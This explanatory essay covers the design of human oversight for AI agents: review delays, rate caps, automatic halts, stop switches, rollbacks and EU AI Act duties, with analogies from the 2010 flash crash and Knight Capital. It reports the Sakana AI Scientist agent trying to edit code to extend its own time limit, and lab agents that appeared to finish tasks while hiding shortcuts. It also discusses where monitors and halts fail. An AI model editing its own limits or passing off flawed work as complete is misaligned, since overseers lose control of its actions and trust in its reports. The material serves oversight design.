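If the overseer prepares for a plan that the agent then changes, the preparation itself becomes a disturbance. Suppose the plan lists a new task type at noon that would raise out-of-scope actions from 4 to 14 an hour, and the overseer tightens the instructions to match. If the agent postpones the task until 14:00, the instructions are far too strict at noon, and the agent refuses nearly everything near the edge of its scope until looser instructions take effect at 12:30. When the task starts, the instructions are back to normal, and the agent takes 5 extra out-of-scope actions before the overseer can respond.

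How far an overseer should trust the agent's plans depends on how accurate past plans have been. If planned and actual disturbances have equal variance and a correlation of r, an overseer who acts on the plan in full leaves 2(1 − r) times the original variance, which is an improvement only if r is above one half. Scaling the response by r leaves 1 − r² times the original variance, which is never worse than ignoring the plan. If the agent writes its plans mainly to win approval, r may be close to zero.

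Reading plans also takes time. If the reviewer spends 5 minutes reading a plan every hour, that adds an eleventh case per hour, which by the queue formula doubles the average delay from 30 minutes to an hour. Plans help a busy reviewer only if each one saves at least as much review time later as it takes to read.

### Limits that work without a reviewer

A permission, a spending cap or an automatic halt acts at once, so the delay τ doesn't affect it. A cap on the rate of some action also limits how many wrong actions an agent can take before the overseer responds. If an agent can send at most 40 emails an hour outside the company, it can send at most 20 wrong ones in half an hour.

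Fixed limits can also slow or stop the growth of errors, which no amount of correction can do. In the shared record example, an error stays in use for 20 minutes and leads to 2.4 copies, or 0.12 a minute. If entries expire after 8 minutes on average, each error leads to 0.96 copies, and errors no longer grow by themselves. That is barely enough, because copying still multiplies every error from outside by 25. If entries last 4 minutes, each error leads to 0.48 copies and the multiplier is about 2. The drawback is that useful entries expire just as quickly.

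Financial markets have used automatic trading halts in real failures. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Much of the selling was in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the findings of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the minutes before 2:45 p.m., one firm's selling program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, of the 75,000 it was to sell. Altogether, investors trading for their own reasons, rather than as middlemen, sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought.

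At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then began to recover.

The rule counters one kind of self-feeding error. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next order. FIA, the futures industry's association, explains that the pause lets new orders reach the exchange, which can match them with the waiting stop-loss orders. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, likewise says the pause gives participants time to enter, change or cancel orders.

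The halt interrupted the growth without removing the disturbance that had caused the selling. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising.

The episode is good evidence that a very short halt can be enough, though it is only one event. The exchange's owner has an interest in saying the halt worked, but slides from SEC (2010) also show the rebound starting at the halt. Other buyers might have stepped in at that moment even without it.

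The halt also covered only one market. At about 2:45, a second shortage of buyers was developing in individual shares, some of which traded for as little as a penny. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a joint advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short after a major news event.

Five seconds was enough because trading programs could respond within that time. In the running example, five seconds is half the time the agent takes for one action, and no reviewer would have opened the case by then. A halt has to last until the intended responder has acted, which for a human reviewer takes about τ.

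Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had no halt when its order system failed on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and on the eighth an old, unused function started up by mistake. While handling 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of its own. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

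Knight had some of the parts of an automatic limit. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders. An internal system had also sent 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

The threshold for automatically halting an AI agent determines which failures the halt can stop. Suppose the agent in the running example stops whenever the monitor flags 8 actions within 10 minutes. If every action goes out of scope, the agent stops after 80 seconds instead of half an hour. But if out-of-scope actions rise from 4 to 14 an hour, it takes two to three hours on average for 8 flags to fall within 10 minutes. At the normal rate of 10 flags an hour, the agent stops by chance about once every four days of continuous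 work. An automatic halt is therefore useful for sudden bursts of out-of-scope actions, but a reviewer is still needed to catch slow drifts.

Fixed limits fail when they measure the wrong thing or when the agent can change them. Passi and Singh describe a test of a research agent called The AI Scientist by the company Sakana AI. When experiments ran longer than the time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Limits should therefore be stored in a system the agent can't write to. They also need occasional review, because a cap that suited last year's tasks may block many of this year's or permit a harm nobody anticipated.

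### Why stop switches and rollbacks disappoint

A manual stop switch depends on a person, so unlike a fixed limit it has the full delay τ. The stop also has to reach every copy, which took OpenAI about ten days after the alert in July 2026. Stopping in the middle of a job can also be worse than finishing it or never starting, for example when half of a customer database has moved to a new system.

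A rollback restores an earlier state, but only of things the team controls and has copied. It can't recall an email, and if an agent has read a password, the team has to replace the password. A later rollback also destroys more good work, because colleagues and other agents have had longer to build on the agent's results.

Knight's staff tried a kind of rollback during the 45 minutes. Not knowing the cause, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated the faulty old function on those servers too and made the losses worse. A rollback is safe only if someone has established which earlier state was sound, and the time this takes is also part of τ.

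Passi and Singh make the same point about pause buttons, which are useless to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to stop it. They argue that users can intervene in time only if they know what the system can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, and have real control over it.

The fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory, where biologists and computer scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks, like running an analysis or drawing a plot. The team examines outputs, logs and failures afterwards rather than watching the agents work. In several cases an agent seemed to have completed its task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut, used misaligned data or relied on a flawed reference.

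For a feedback loop, such cases are worse than late ones. If the output looks right, the observed deviation is zero, and the overseer corrects nothing, no matter how short the delay is. The fieldwork is qualitative and comes from one laboratory where people were looking for faults, so it can't show how common these cases are elsewhere.

Passi and Singh sort oversight into auditing, real-time monitoring and steering, much like the division into audit, correction and prevention. Steering means shaping the agent's task, constraints and permissions before it starts, so people must foresee what could go wrong. Auditing can find problems they missed, and its findings can improve the next round of steering.

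They also describe a tension between how companies sell agents, as seamless, and what oversight needs, which is deliberate friction in the form of points where people can inspect, redirect or stop the work. The calculations for holds illustrate this tension. If users had to review every action, the agent would lose most of its value. Passi and Singh do not say how much friction is right, but they recommend that companies give overseers the time, training, authority and expertise to act on what they find.

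Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context, but the article sets no maximum delay. A provider could install a working stop button and still leave τ at several hours, although such oversight would be hard to call effective.

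These duties do not apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but an agent is high-risk only if it is part of certain regulated products or its intended use is on a list that includes education and the administration of justice. An agent that edits files for a software company would probably not be high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* also describes the Act's approach to oversight as ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

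### Choosing by delay, growth and reversibility

To choose a remedy, a team can ask the following questions, in order, about each kind of action or disturbance. It should set τ to the delay that only one case in 20 exceeds.

1. **Can the team undo the effects, including those outside its own systems?** If it can't, and a single instance would be too many, the team should forbid the action or hold it for approval.
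2. **Does harm build up over many actions?** If so, a cap on the rate should be no higher than the tolerable number of bad actions divided by τ.
3. **Do errors multiply by themselves?** If they take longer than about 1.4τ to double, a reviewer can contain them. Below 0.7τ, proportional correction fails at any strength, and in between there is little margin. The team then has to limit the copying, or use a monitor whose own delay is at most 0.7 of the doubling time.
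4. **How fast do the remaining disturbances come and go?** A reviewer who corrects cumulatively can take those with periods longer than about 12τ. Faster ones need a monitor that can detect them or a plan that announces them. If neither exists, the reviewer should leave them alone.

In the running example, answering the first question leads to a hold on deletions, payments and similar actions, which make up about 1% of all actions. This shortens the average wait from half an hour to about 10 minutes, with one case in 20 taking longer than 31 minutes. The other steps can use τ = 30 minutes, which is now a cautious figure for planning.

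For ordinary emails, suppose the company could accept 20 mistaken ones before anyone steps in. The cap is then 40 an hour. Without the hold, 5% of cases would take longer than 90 minutes, and the cap would have to be 13 an hour.

If the agents share a record in which errors double every 10 minutes, a reviewer can't contain them, because the doubling time is below the threshold of 0.7τ, or 21 minutes. Making entries expire after 4 minutes on average stops the growth. If the work needs entries that last longer, a monitor has to find and remove the errors within about 7 minutes.

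The reviewer still has to correct drift with periods longer than about 6 hours, at a strength of k = 1 per hour or less. An automatic halt after 8 flags in 10 minutes handles sudden bursts. The agent's plans are worth adding if past plans predicted its conduct well and reading them saves the reviewer more time than it takes.

Each of these changes alters the queue and therefore the delay τ. If a hold covers too many actions, the reviewer may approve them without reading them, and a new monitor may raise more false alarms than the reviewer can handle. The team should therefore measure the delay again after a few weeks and repeat the test with planted deviations before it gives the agent more freedom. If an action can't be undone, can't wait for approval and can't be usefully capped, none of these remedies makes a 30-minute review sufficient, and the agent should not have permission to take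 that action.
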